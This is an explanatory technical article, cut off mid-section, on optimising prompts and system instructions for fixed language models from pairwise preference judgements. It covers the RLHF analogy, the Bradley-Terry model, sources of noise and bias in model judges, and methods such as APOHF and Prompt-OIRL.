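# Optimising prompts and instructions from preference feedback

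## What it means to optimise text from preferences

A language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers set during training) and on its input text. Preference-based prompt optimisation keeps the weights fixed and improves the text, using judgements about which of two outputs is better.

A shop might run a customer-support assistant on a model it rents from another company. The shop can't change the model, but it writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every customer's message. It has two drafts of this prompt. Draft A asks for brief replies with a link to the returns policy. Draft B asks the assistant to restate the customer's problem and then list the steps that will fix it. When a customer writes in about a lamp that arrived cracked, the shop runs the model on that message once under each draft. An employee reads both replies without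 knowing which draft produced which, and prefers the one from draft B. After repeating this for a few dozen messages, the shop can keep the draft that won more often or write a third to compare with it.

The rented model is the *target model*, the one whose behaviour should improve while its weights stay fixed. The system prompt is a *text component*, which is any written part of an AI system that shapes its behaviour, such as a list of principles or a stored user profile. Each of the employee's verdicts is a *comparison*, and it counts as a verdict on the two prompts as well as on the two replies. The employee is the *judge*, a role that another language model fills in much of the recent work.

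A method that optimises text can be called *non-parametric* because it does not change the target model's weights, which machine-learning researchers call parameters. It may still train other networks, for instance one that predicts the judge's choices. In statistics, "non-parametric" roughly describes a method that does not fix the number of parameters in advance.

The main practical reason to work this way is that most leading models are available only through interfaces that take in text and send text back (*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, 2025), which rules out any method that needs the weights. The employee compares replies instead of marking each one out of ten because people find comparisons easier to give and give them more reliably. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue this for ordinary chatbot users in *Prompt Optimization with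 Human Feedback*. However, a comparison on its own doesn't show how much better the winner was, or why (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, 2024).

### The model: reinforcement learning from human feedback

The procedure is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training weights on human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave RLHF its modern form, working with Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their picks, and the agent learned to score well with that network. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand.

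In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained the model to imitate answers people had written, and three more stages followed.

1. Comparisons. Labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same request. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. The labellers agreed with one another a little under three quarters of the time, so the data was noisy from the start.
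2. A reward model. A separate network took in a request and an output and returned a single number. Training pushed the number for the preferred output above the number for its rival.
3. A search for a policy that scores well. A *policy* is a model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights so that the outputs earned higher numbers from the reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty guards against *overoptimisation*, in which the measured score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

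Each stage has a counterpart when the thing being searched for is a piece of text.

| Stage | Search over weights | Search over text |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | People pick the better of several outputs from a model in training | A judge picks the better of two outputs from the fixed target model, each produced under a different prompt |
| Reward model | A network predicts which output people would prefer | A *score model* predicts how good a prompt or its output will seem; some methods skip this stage |
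| Search for a policy | Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights | The search chooses among existing prompts, or a language model writes new ones |

The reward model is the part of RLHF that text search can most easily do without. RLHF needs one because the policy produces far more outputs than people could read. Christiano's team collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and used a reward model to score the rest. A prompt search can be much smaller. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs ten rounds of improvement on three sample questions per round, so a model judge can make every comparison. A reward model becomes worth training again when the judge is a person with limited patience.

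Prompt optimisation also has no automatic counterpart to the penalty for drift. A bad prompt can't damage the target model, since deleting the prompt restores the old behaviour. But the search can still push the prompt towards strange wording or whatever pleases the judge, so the search's designer has to decide whether to restrain it.

### The objective

Write $D$ for the inputs that the system will meet (here, customers' messages), $M$ for the target model, and $u(x,y)$ for the utility of output $y$ as an answer to input $x$: how good the judge would find it if she could place it on a scale. The best prompt is then

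$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim M(\cdot\mid p,x)}\big[u(x,y)\big].$$

Optimising the prompt means choosing the $p$ whose replies have the highest average utility. The average is over many sampled messages $x$ and the replies $y$ that the fixed model produces from $p$ and $x$.

RLHF maximises over the weights $\theta$:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

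Here $\pi_{\theta}$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward model's estimate of utility, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

RLHF and prompt optimisation differ in the output distributions they can reach. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compares the two objectives and quotes the known ideal solution to the RLHF problem, in which the old probability of each output is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. With $\beta=1$, if one output's reward is one point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7. Weight training can therefore, in principle,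 shift the odds between any two outputs the model could produce. In prompt optimisation the model is fixed, so each prompt produces one distribution of outputs, and the search can only choose among those distributions.

The formula above assumes one prompt for all inputs. Trivedi's team study a variant with a *rewriter*, a second model that improves each incoming prompt before it reaches the target model. The search is again over weights, but the rewriter's rather than the target model's, and a KL penalty keeps the rewriter close to its starting point.

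The formula also assumes that the customer sees a single reply drawn at random. Some operators instead draw several replies and keep the best one. Maximising the average is then the wrong goal, because a prompt whose replies vary widely in quality can produce a better best reply out of eight than a prompt whose replies are all decent. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* presents a theoretical analysis in which choosing the prompt without considering the sampling method can lead to misaligned results.

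### The Bradley-Terry model

Nobody can look up $u$. The judge reveals only which of two options she prefers, and she isn't perfectly consistent, so the search needs a rule that links hidden utilities to visible choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(u_a-u_b)\big)}.$$

Two texts with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The text with the higher utility has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

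Learning uses the formula in reverse, to estimate utilities from recorded choices. If draft B wins 73 of 100 comparisons against draft A, the best estimate is that B's utility is about 1 higher than A's. With many options, the fitting procedure looks for the utilities that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model this way. Only differences between utilities enter the formula, so adding ten points to every utility doesn't change the predicted choices. They therefore had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scale until the answers written by their labellers had an average score of zero.

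The model gives each option a single number, so it cannot represent a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also predicts the choice with near certainty when the gap between two numbers is very large, but people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer. Christiano's team allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

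Prompts pose a further difficulty because the judge compares replies, while the search has to choose between prompts. Applying the Bradley-Terry curve to the average difference in utility gives a different win rate from applying it to each pair of replies and then averaging. Suppose draft A's reply is better than draft B's by 4 on the 30% of messages about refunds, where it wins 98% of the time, and worse by 1 on the other 70%, where it wins 27% of the time. Draft A's average utility is higher by 0.5, but it wins only 48% of comparisons. A search that counts wins would therefore keep draft B, while the objective in the previous section favours draft A. Lin and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly to prompts and treat variation between replies as part of the noise. That simplification seems fair when one prompt is better by a similar margin everywhere, but risky when each prompt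 is better on different kinds of message.

### A short history

Learning from preferences is older than language models. According to the survey by Jiang and colleagues, agents in the 2000s learned from numerical rewards given by people, and comparisons were introduced later, which are easier to give but harder to learn from.

A footnote in the InstructGPT paper records an early case of choosing text by preference. To give their trained model a fair baseline, two researchers each spent an hour looking for a passage that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before users' requests. They kept the passage that scored highest under the reward model. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the passage in 71%. Under Bradley-Terry those figures correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9, so the passage roughly halved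 the gap. This is a loose estimate, because the figures have error bars of three and four percentage points.

Early methods for automatic prompt search relied on known correct answers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which shows a language model a few worked input-output pairs, asks it to guess the instruction behind them, and keeps the guesses that most often lead the target model to the correct output. Its instructions did as well as or better than human-written ones on 24 small language tasks. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which gives a model a list of earlier prompts with their accuracies and asks for a better one. With one prompt it found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", Google's PaLM 2-L scored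 80.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step". Both methods need a training set with answers to compute accuracy, and a support desk has no such answers for cases like the cracked lamp.

Preference data entered prompt optimisation in 2023, when *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) used human preferences to improve users' prompts. In 2024 Lin's team built a search that uses only a person's comparisons, and later methods used only a model's. Xiang's method keeps a new prompt whenever a model judge prefers its outputs to those of the current best. On five benchmarks with right answers, it averaged 66.9 without using those answers during the search, while OPRO, which did use them, averaged 66.6. The search cost an average of $0.15 per benchmark, against OPRO's $4.51. The difference in score is too small to mean much, and a version of Xiang's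 method with a different model writing the prompts scored 66.3, but searching without the right answers does not seem to have hurt performance on these benchmarks. Later in 2025 Wu, Verma and colleagues, in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), studied which prompts a model judge should compare when each comparison costs money.

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) requires only a starting prompt and a plain-language description of a good output from the user. Labelled data is still common, though. GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely adopted optimisers that the paper compares with its own method, both learn from labelled examples. Feedback Descent, a preference-based method from 2025, also relies on labels, which it uses to compute its comparisons.

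## Collecting comparisons between prompts

To compare two prompts, a judge only needs to see their outputs. A single verdict is weak evidence about the prompts, because a poor prompt sometimes produces the better reply. The search therefore relies on a *win rate*, the share of inputs on which the judge prefers one prompt's output to the other's. Wu and colleagues estimate it as a plain average over $n$ inputs:

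$$\hat{\mu}(p_i,p_j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{judge prefers the output of } p_i \text{ on input } x_k\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 when the judge prefers the output of $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. An estimate above one half puts $p_i$ ahead, but a small lead can easily be due to chance. If the true win rate is $w$, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. A prompt that wins 60% of the time needs about 100 inputs before its lead over 50% reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, and one that wins 55% of the time needs about 400. With the few dozen messages in the shop's trial, a draft would have to win about two-thirds of the comparisons to reach that threshold.

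### Where the noise comes from

Verdicts vary for three reasons. The shop happened to draw these messages and not others. The target model writes a different reply each time it runs. And the judge may choose differently if she sees the same two replies again. Let $W$ be 1 if draft B wins and 0 if it loses, $x$ the message and $y$ the pair of replies. The variance of a single verdict then splits into three parts:

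$$\mathrm{Var}(W)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[W\mid x]\big)}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y(\mathbb{E}[W\mid x,y])\big]}_{\text{outputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathrm{Var}(W\mid x,y)\big]}_{\text{judge}}.$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the first two kinds of noise on tests with right answers, where no judge is involved. When two models answered the same questions, the randomness of their outputs usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. The balance depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the outputs contributed more noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the questions contributed more at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang compared models rather than prompts, so the proportions may not apply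 to comparisons between prompts.

A second verdict on the same two replies reduces only the noise from the judge. Judging new replies to the same message also reduces the noise from the replies, and judging replies to a new message reduces the noise from the choice of message as well. If messages are plentiful and verdicts are the shop's main cost, each verdict should use a new message. Repeated verdicts make more sense when messages are scarce or when replies cost more to produce than to judge. Xiang's method takes a majority vote of three judge calls in each round. This reduces the noise from the judge, but the result still depends on only three sample questions.

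This repetition does not remove *bias*, a tendency to err in the same direction each time. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on improving judges' instructions, lists three biases that earlier studies found in model judges. The order of the two outputs affects the choice (position bias), long or fluent answers do better than they deserve, and models favour outputs from their own family. Switching to a more capable judge does not by itself eliminate these biases.

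### Running a fair comparison

Both prompts should be tested on the same inputs. Wang likens using different inputs to comparing two students who sat different years' exams, where the one with the higher mark may have had easier questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an analysis that ignores pairing (matching the two models' results on each problem) can detect only a difference of 11 percentage points or more between models that solve about half the problems. A paired analysis can detect 8 points, and one that also averages several answers to each problem can detect 2 to 4. Two prompts for the same target model probably succeed and fail on many of the same inputs, so pairing should help at least as much when comparing prompts.

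The judge should not know which prompt produced which output, and preferably shouldn't see the prompts at all. Singhal and colleagues withhold both prompts from their model judge so that it assesses the outputs rather than the prompts' stated aims. For example, Draft B tells the assistant to list the steps that will fix the problem, and a judge who had read that instruction might credit the reply for a list that doesn't help.

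On tasks with many questions, Singhal's team show the judge up to 50 answers from each prompt and ask for one overall verdict. The judge can then notice a fault that recurs across answers. However, the search gets one verdict instead of up to 50 from separate comparisons, so it has no win rate to show how close the two prompts were. There are also no other verdicts to offset any position bias.

The order of the two replies needs to be controlled because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Suppose the shop uses a model judge on 100 messages. On 70 of them, the judge decides by content and prefers draft B's reply 49 times. On the other 30, the replies are similar and it always picks the first one. If the shop always puts draft A's reply first, draft B wins only 49 of 100 and the shop keeps the wrong draft. If it randomises the order, as Wu and colleagues do, draft B wins about 64. Randomising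 turns the bias into noise, which pulls the win rate towards one half but doesn't favour either draft.

A stricter option is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, do this when a model compares two drawings written as code, and they declare a winner only if both verdicts agree. If the verdicts conflict, they try again, up to three times, and then discard the pair. In the shop's example, this would discard the 30 similar pairs and leave draft B with 49 wins out of 70. This method needs at least twice as many judge calls, and the 70% win rate describes only the messages on which the drafts differed noticeably. In their experiments on prompts, Lee and colleagues computed the comparisons from correct answers instead, so those experiments don't show how much the check helps in prompt search.

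*UPA* (2026), a method that searches for prompts without labelled data, includes a warning in the judge's instructions not to favour the first response blindly. The warning adds almost no computation, but a model may not follow it, while swapping the order of the responses works even if the judge remains biased.

The last choice is which verdicts to allow. *UPA* allows five: either response can be slightly or significantly better, or the two can tie. With a tie option, the judge doesn't have to guess between near-identical responses. Separating slight from significant wins also keeps some information about margins that a plain count of wins loses. In the earlier example, draft A was much better on the 30% of messages about refunds and slightly worse on the rest. With an error-free judge, a count of wins puts draft B ahead by 0.4 points per message. If a significant win counts double, the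 lead shrinks to 0.1, which still favours the wrong draft.

### Comparing outputs or scoring them

The alternative to comparison is *numeric scoring*, in which the judge scores each output separately and the search keeps the prompt with the highest average. These scores are hard to calibrate because the judge has to apply the same standard to every output without seeing another to compare it with. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 out of 5 can't separate good prompts from very good ones.

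Wu and colleagues tested both formats in their Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO), using MS MARCO, a set of real questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine with human-written answers. They selected prompts from a fixed pool of 50 candidates in two ways. One used a model judge's comparisons, and the other used the same kind of judge to score each prompt's outputs from 1 to 5, without access to the right answers. Across four types of question and two judge models, the prompt selected by comparison performed better on held-out questions in 7 of 8 combinations.

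This is reasonable but modest evidence. If the two formats were equally good, one would still win at least seven of eight independent contests about 7% of the time. These contests were not fully independent, because both judges worked on the same four question types. The final measure was itself a numeric score from a model, although that model could see the reference answers.

Numeric scoring still has two advantages over pairwise comparison. It needs fewer judgments when there are many candidates. Scoring 50 prompts takes 50 judgments per input, while comparing every pair takes 1,225, so searches that use comparisons have to choose which pairs to judge. A score on a fixed scale can also show that every candidate is bad, whereas a comparison only shows which of two candidates is better.

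### When the judge can't do the task

A sound procedure does not help if the judge can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. On three tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, Wu and colleagues measured how often the judge picked the correct answer when two prompts led the target model to different answers. A judge that guessed would score 0.50.

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
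|---|---|---|
| Naming a shape from drawing commands | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Tracking seven objects as they change places | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Working out who is lying from a chain of statements | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The weak result on shapes carried over to the choice of prompt. For each task, the team ran the search on 20 prompts of known accuracy, with Llama as judge. On the tracking and lying tasks, the search's leading prompt ended up second or third best of the 20. On shapes, it stayed between sixth and eighth. With an ideal judge that always picked the more accurate prompt, the search found the best one within four rounds. In the main experiment, the prompt selected for the shapes task using Llama's comparisons scored 59.8%, while the one selected from the same pool using known correct answers scored 71.2%.

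A short calculation shows why accuracy near one half does so much damage. Take the questions on which exactly one of two prompts leads to the right answer. Let $f$ be the share of these on which the better prompt is right, and let $q$ be the judge's accuracy. The better prompt's win rate on these questions is

$$fq+(1-f)(1-q)=\tfrac12+2\left(f-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.7. With $q=0.87$, the better prompt wins 65% of the time, and its lead reaches two standard errors after about 40 comparisons. With $q=0.59$, it wins only 54% of the time and needs about 770 comparisons for the same confidence. At $q=0.5$, the last term is zero, and no number of comparisons can show which prompt is better. Taking the majority of three votes from the judge would raise its accuracy only from 0.59 to 0.63 if its errors were independent, and not at all if it made the same mistake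 each time.

The formula also assumes that the judge errs equally often whichever prompt is better. A judge biased towards confident explanations may err mostly in favour of one prompt, and more comparisons would then increase the search's confidence in the wrong choice.

Singhal and colleagues found a similar failure with a stronger judge. The task was to decide whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the judge, GPT-5, answers only 72% of such questions correctly. Without the right answers, it identified the better of two prompts between 42% and 54% of the time, and showing it 50 examples instead of 5 didn't help. When the team supplied the right answers, its accuracy rose from 54% with 5 examples to 90% with 50. These figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy because they count ties as correct.

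The same judge did well without right answers when it could check the requirements directly. On IFEval-Hard, a set of writing requests with rules such as a word limit or a required keyword, it picked the better prompt 82% of the time. So a judge can sometimes recognise a good output even if it can't produce one. Lee and colleagues rely on this in their drawing experiments, since a model can compare two pictures of a unicorn even if it struggles to write the code for a good one. Judging is only slightly easier than producing in multiple-choice reasoning, because choosing between two answers requires most of the work of solving the problem. Support desk replies fall somewhere in between. A model can recognise a clear and polite reply, but without the returns policy it can't tell which of two such replies offers a refund that the shop doesn't give.

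Two prompts are also hard to compare on questions where they lead to the same answer. Wu's team asked the judge to compare the reasoning instead, but found these verdicts less reliable. One remedy they tried was to give the winner 0.7 of a win and the loser 0.3. This often made progress steadier on tasks where the judge was poor at assessing reasoning.

### How well model judges match people

Open-ended tasks may have no right answer to check the judge against, so the natural standard is what people prefer. There is little evidence on how well judges match those preferences when selecting prompts. Wu and colleagues provide one of the few direct checks, along with a test that uses other models.

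The test with other models addresses a circularity in their MS MARCO results. Llama 3.3 both guided the search and scored the final prompts, so the search might have found prompts that Llama in particular would score highly. The team drew 10 prompts at random from those PDO had produced and 10 from Xiang's method, and had models from other families re-score the same stored outputs against the reference answers. PDO's prompts scored higher with every judge, by 0.18 points on the five-point scale with Llama, 0.12 with Mistral-Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

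This makes it unlikely that Llama's preferences explain the whole advantage. But the re-scoring covered only one of the four question types, and the smallest margin is not much larger than the spread of 0.06 reported around each average. Judges from different companies may also share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, in which case their agreement would not show that people prefer the outputs.

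*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) compares prompts tuned for strict and lenient judges on legal questions. Prompts tuned for a lenient judge transferred better to strict judges than prompts tuned for a strict judge did to lenient ones, and sometimes beat prompts tuned for the strict judge itself. The paper attributes this to tuning for strict judges, which produces narrow prompts that fit the training cases too closely. The search used a single estimate of each prompt's performance, with no measure of uncertainty, so the finding needs repeating before anyone chooses a lenient judge because of it.

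To check Llama's scores against human judgment, Wu's team gave 10 graduate student volunteers 20 MS MARCO examples, five from each question type. Each student saw the question and two unlabelled outputs in random order, one from PDO's prompt and one from Xiang's, and chose the better one. On average, 87% of the students preferred the output that Llama had scored higher.

That figure is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable sample. The team used only examples where Llama's scores differed, so the check leaves out ties where people might have had a preference. It also tested Llama as the final scorer, with access to the reference answers. The judge that guides the search has no reference answers and probably does worse.

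*PromptOps* recommends comparing a judge's agreement with people with how often those people agree with each other, but that comparison is missing here. If an average of 87% of ten students sided with Llama, two students could have agreed with each other anywhere from 75% to 100% of the time. At 75%, Llama would match a student at least as well as another student does, but at 100% it would contradict a unanimous group on about one example in eight.

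### What people add and what they cost

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues sort the sources of preference data into people, models and simple rules. People are the most direct source, and a support desk employee knows things that a model judge may not, such as which promises the warehouse can keep. But people are expensive and slow. Labellers also differ from one another and can misunderstand what the researchers want, which has badly lowered the quality of the data in some projects. In prompt search, each new prompt produces outputs that nobody has judged, so stored comparisons don't remove the need for new ones.

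Models are much cheaper than people, and according to the survey their feedback has matched or exceeded human feedback in summarisation and dialogue, though it is more prone to factual errors and incoherence. Those results come from training a model's weights with feedback on many examples, so they don't show that a model can reliably choose between two similar prompts.

A person can also write a *critique*, which explains the reason for their choice. In the drawing experiments by Lee and colleagues, typical critiques asked for a different stroke width or for legs that joined the unicorn's body. Whoever writes the next prompt can act on a critique, even if it concerns a prompt that lost. But critiques take longer to write than choices, and they are harder to combine because they may contradict one another, whereas choices can be counted to give a win rate.

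If an employee corrects the assistant's reply before sending it, the shop learns that she prefers her version and exactly which words she changed. But this is a comparison between the reply and her own text, not between replies from the two prompt drafts. To rank the drafts, the shop would have to measure how much employees edit the replies from each one, which amounts to numeric scoring. It would also have to allow for employees who edit more when they have more time.

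The cheapest signals come from ordinary use, such as whether a customer clicks the link in a reply or writes in again the next day. They are plentiful and come from the people the system serves. However, each customer normally receives only one reply, so the signals aren't paired, and the shop needs far more of them than paired comparisons to detect the same difference. They are also ambiguous, since a customer who doesn't write again may be satisfied or may have given up. The survey describes a related shortcut in which researchers build comparisons from votes on question-and-answer websites, assuming that the answer with more upvotes is better. Preference data from rules of this kind costs little, but it is noisy and needs filtering.

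A shop with limited staff time can let a model make most of the comparisons and have two employees independently judge a random sample of the same pairs. Comparing the model's verdicts with one employee's shows how often the model matches a person, and comparing the two employees' verdicts shows how much agreement to expect between people. The pairs on which both employees disagree with the model are the first places to look for a fault in its instructions.

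## Learning a score that predicts preferences

A win rate describes only the two prompts compared. After comparing drafts A and B, the shop still knows nothing about draft C. With many drafts, comparing every pair would take too many verdicts.

A score model needs fewer comparisons because it learns what the winning prompts have in common. If several prompts that ask for numbered steps have won their comparisons, the model will predict a high score for another prompt that asks for steps, even though nobody has compared that prompt with any other. The model can detect the similarity because its input is each prompt's *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

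### How APOHF works

Lin and colleagues call their search method Automated Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback (APOHF). The user describes the task with a few worked examples or a first attempt at a prompt, and a language model writes a fixed pool of candidate prompts from that description. MPNet, a small pretrained language model, converts each candidate into an embedding $x$. A neural network with weights $\theta$ and two hidden layers of 32 units then predicts the candidate's score, $h(x;\theta)$.

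Each round has four steps.

1. Train the network from scratch on every comparison so far.
2. Take the prompt with the highest predicted score. Call it the favourite.
3. Choose a challenger whose predicted score is high, very uncertain, or both.
4. Run the target model under both prompts, show the user the two responses and record which one she prefers.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, so the difference between two predicted scores sets the probability that one prompt beats the other. Let $y_s$ be 1 if prompt $x_{s,1}$ won in round $s$ and 0 if $x_{s,2}$ won, and let $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In round $t$, training minimises

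$$\ell_t(\theta)=-\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\Big[y_s\log\sigma\big(h(x_{s,1};\theta)-h(x_{s,2};\theta)\big)+(1-y_s)\log\sigma\big(h(x_{s,2};\theta)-h(x_{s,1};\theta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to this loss if the winner's predicted score is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. The last term penalises large weights, with $\lambda=0.1$. Some such penalty is necessary because the network has over 1,000 connections between its hidden layers alone, while the experiments stopped after 150 rounds.

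The challenger is the prompt with the highest *upper confidence bound*, which is its predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$x_{t,2}=\arg\max_{x}\;h(x;\theta_t)+\nu\,\big\|\nabla h(x;\theta_t)-\nabla h(x_{t,1};\theta_t)\big\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}},\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\varphi_s\varphi_s^{\top}.$$

The gradient $\nabla h(x;\theta_t)$ gives how much the prediction for $x$ would change after a small change in each weight. The vector $\varphi_s$ is the difference between the gradients of the two prompts in round $s$, so $V$ summarises how earlier pairs differed. The notation $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ means $\sqrt{z^{\top}V^{-1}z}$, which is small when earlier pairs differed in the same way as $z$ and large when they didn't. The constant $\nu$ controls the size of the bonus.

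As a simpler case, suppose the score were a weighted sum of two features of a prompt, the length of reply it asks for and the tone it asks for. The gradient is then the two feature values. After ten comparisons between prompts that differed by one unit in length but not in tone, $V$ has 10.1 on its diagonal for length and 0.1 for tone. With $\nu=1$, a challenger one unit away from the favourite in length gets a bonus of 0.3, and one that is one unit away in tone gets 3.2. The search will therefore try the tone challenger unless its predicted score is at least 2.8 lower than the length challenger's.

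Without the bonus, the favourite and the challenger would be the same prompt, the one with the highest predicted score. Lin and colleagues found that setting $\nu$ to zero hurt performance, while raising it to 10 made little difference. They explain the second result by noting that the favourite is still chosen on predicted score alone.

The theoretical argument for this rule is only a sketch, and it assumes that utility is a linear function of the embedding. If the uncertainty estimates are valid, the total amount by which the favourite and the challenger fall short of the best prompt in the pool is at most three times the challenger's bonus. The search can therefore show the user bad prompts only while it is still uncertain about the pair.

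When the comparisons end, APOHF trains the network once more and reports the prompt with the highest predicted score among those the user has judged. Counting wins would be a poor guide because the prompts were compared with different alternatives, and many appeared only once or twice. By excluding untried prompts, APOHF avoids recommending one on a prediction alone, but it may miss a better prompt that the user never judged.

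### How APOHF performed

Lin and colleagues compared APOHF with three alternatives. Random search ignores the feedback. Linear dueling bandits replace the neural network with a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Double Thompson sampling represents its uncertainty with ten networks and samples from them to pick both prompts. APOHF did best on all three sets of tasks.

The largest set contained 30 small text tasks, such as giving antonyms or sorting words. For each task, ChatGPT wrote 200 candidate instructions, each from five worked examples. Progress varied widely between tasks. APOHF found an instruction with perfect accuracy after four rounds when the task was to output a word's second letter. When the task was to choose the larger of two animals, its reported instruction had an accuracy of 0.30 at the start, 0.55 after 60 rounds and 1.00 after 120. For classifying sentiment, accuracy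 was still zero after 60 rounds and reached 0.90 after 120. The start was probably slow because many instructions in the pool scored zero, and the result of comparing two of those is random.

The image experiments used DALL-E 3 and four described scenes, including a garden and a café. One prompt in each pool of 200 served as the ideal, and a prompt's utility was the similarity between its image and the ideal prompt's image. The network took embeddings of the images, not the prompts, as input, so the search needed an image from every candidate before it could score the pool. The test was somewhat easy because the researchers had placed the ideal prompt and ten close rephrasings in each pool, whereas a real user may want an image that none of the candidates produces.

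In the third set, the search chose among responses instead of prompts. ChatGPT wrote 50 responses to each of ten questions, and the network scored an embedding of the question and the response together. The search took the questions in turn, so each had received only two comparisons by round 20. By then the score of the chosen answer to a question about things to do in Atlantic City had risen from 82 to 180. Lin and colleagues then replaced APOHF's choice of pairs with random pairs while still training the network. The results were clearly worse, so the score model alone does not explain APOHF's lead.

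No people took part in these experiments. In the response experiments, a GPT-2 model trained on human judgements of helpfulness provided the utilities. In the instruction experiments, a prompt's utility was its accuracy on 20 validation questions, and a program sampled the winner of each pair using Bradley-Terry probabilities.

Raw accuracies would make such a simulated user almost indifferent. For two prompts with accuracies of 90% and 60%, the probability that the better one wins is

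$$\sigma(0.9-0.6)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3}}\approx 0.57 .$$

With only direct comparisons between these two prompts, the search would need about 180 for the lead to reach two standard errors, more than the 150 in a whole run.

The actual runs were much less noisy. According to an appendix, the researchers first rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 to keep the feedback from being too noisy. If accuracies in the pool had a standard deviation of 0.2, rescaling would turn the gap between 90% and 60% into 15, and the better prompt would practically always win. Even a difference of one validation question would become 2.5, giving the better prompt a 92% chance of winning.

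People are less consistent than the simulated user, as the disagreements among the InstructGPT labellers showed. A shop employee would also judge replies to one message at a time, whereas the simulated user's choices were in effect based on each prompt's accuracy on all 20 questions. When Lin and colleagues added noise to the response experiments, APOHF's lead shrank, and with enough noise all the methods performed about equally. APOHF's advantage over simpler methods therefore depends on a fairly consistent judge, and these experiments don't show how large that advantage would be with a real person.

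### Choosing a prompt for each question

APOHF searches for one prompt to use on every input. In *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) instead train a score model and use it to choose a prompt for each question. Their method, Prompt-OIRL, learns *offline*, from existing records without new trials. Researchers already produce such records when they test prompts on public benchmarks, because they record which prompts led the target model to answer each question correctly.

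The records covered six well-known prompts for school arithmetic, including "Let's think step by step" and a prompt that asks for a discussion between three experts. For a question $q$ and a prompt $p$, the score model takes both embeddings and returns a number $\Upsilon(q,p)$. Let $r$ be 1 if the target model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. Training minimises the average of

$$-\,r\log\sigma\big(\Upsilon(q,p)\big)-(1-r)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Upsilon(q,p))\big).$$

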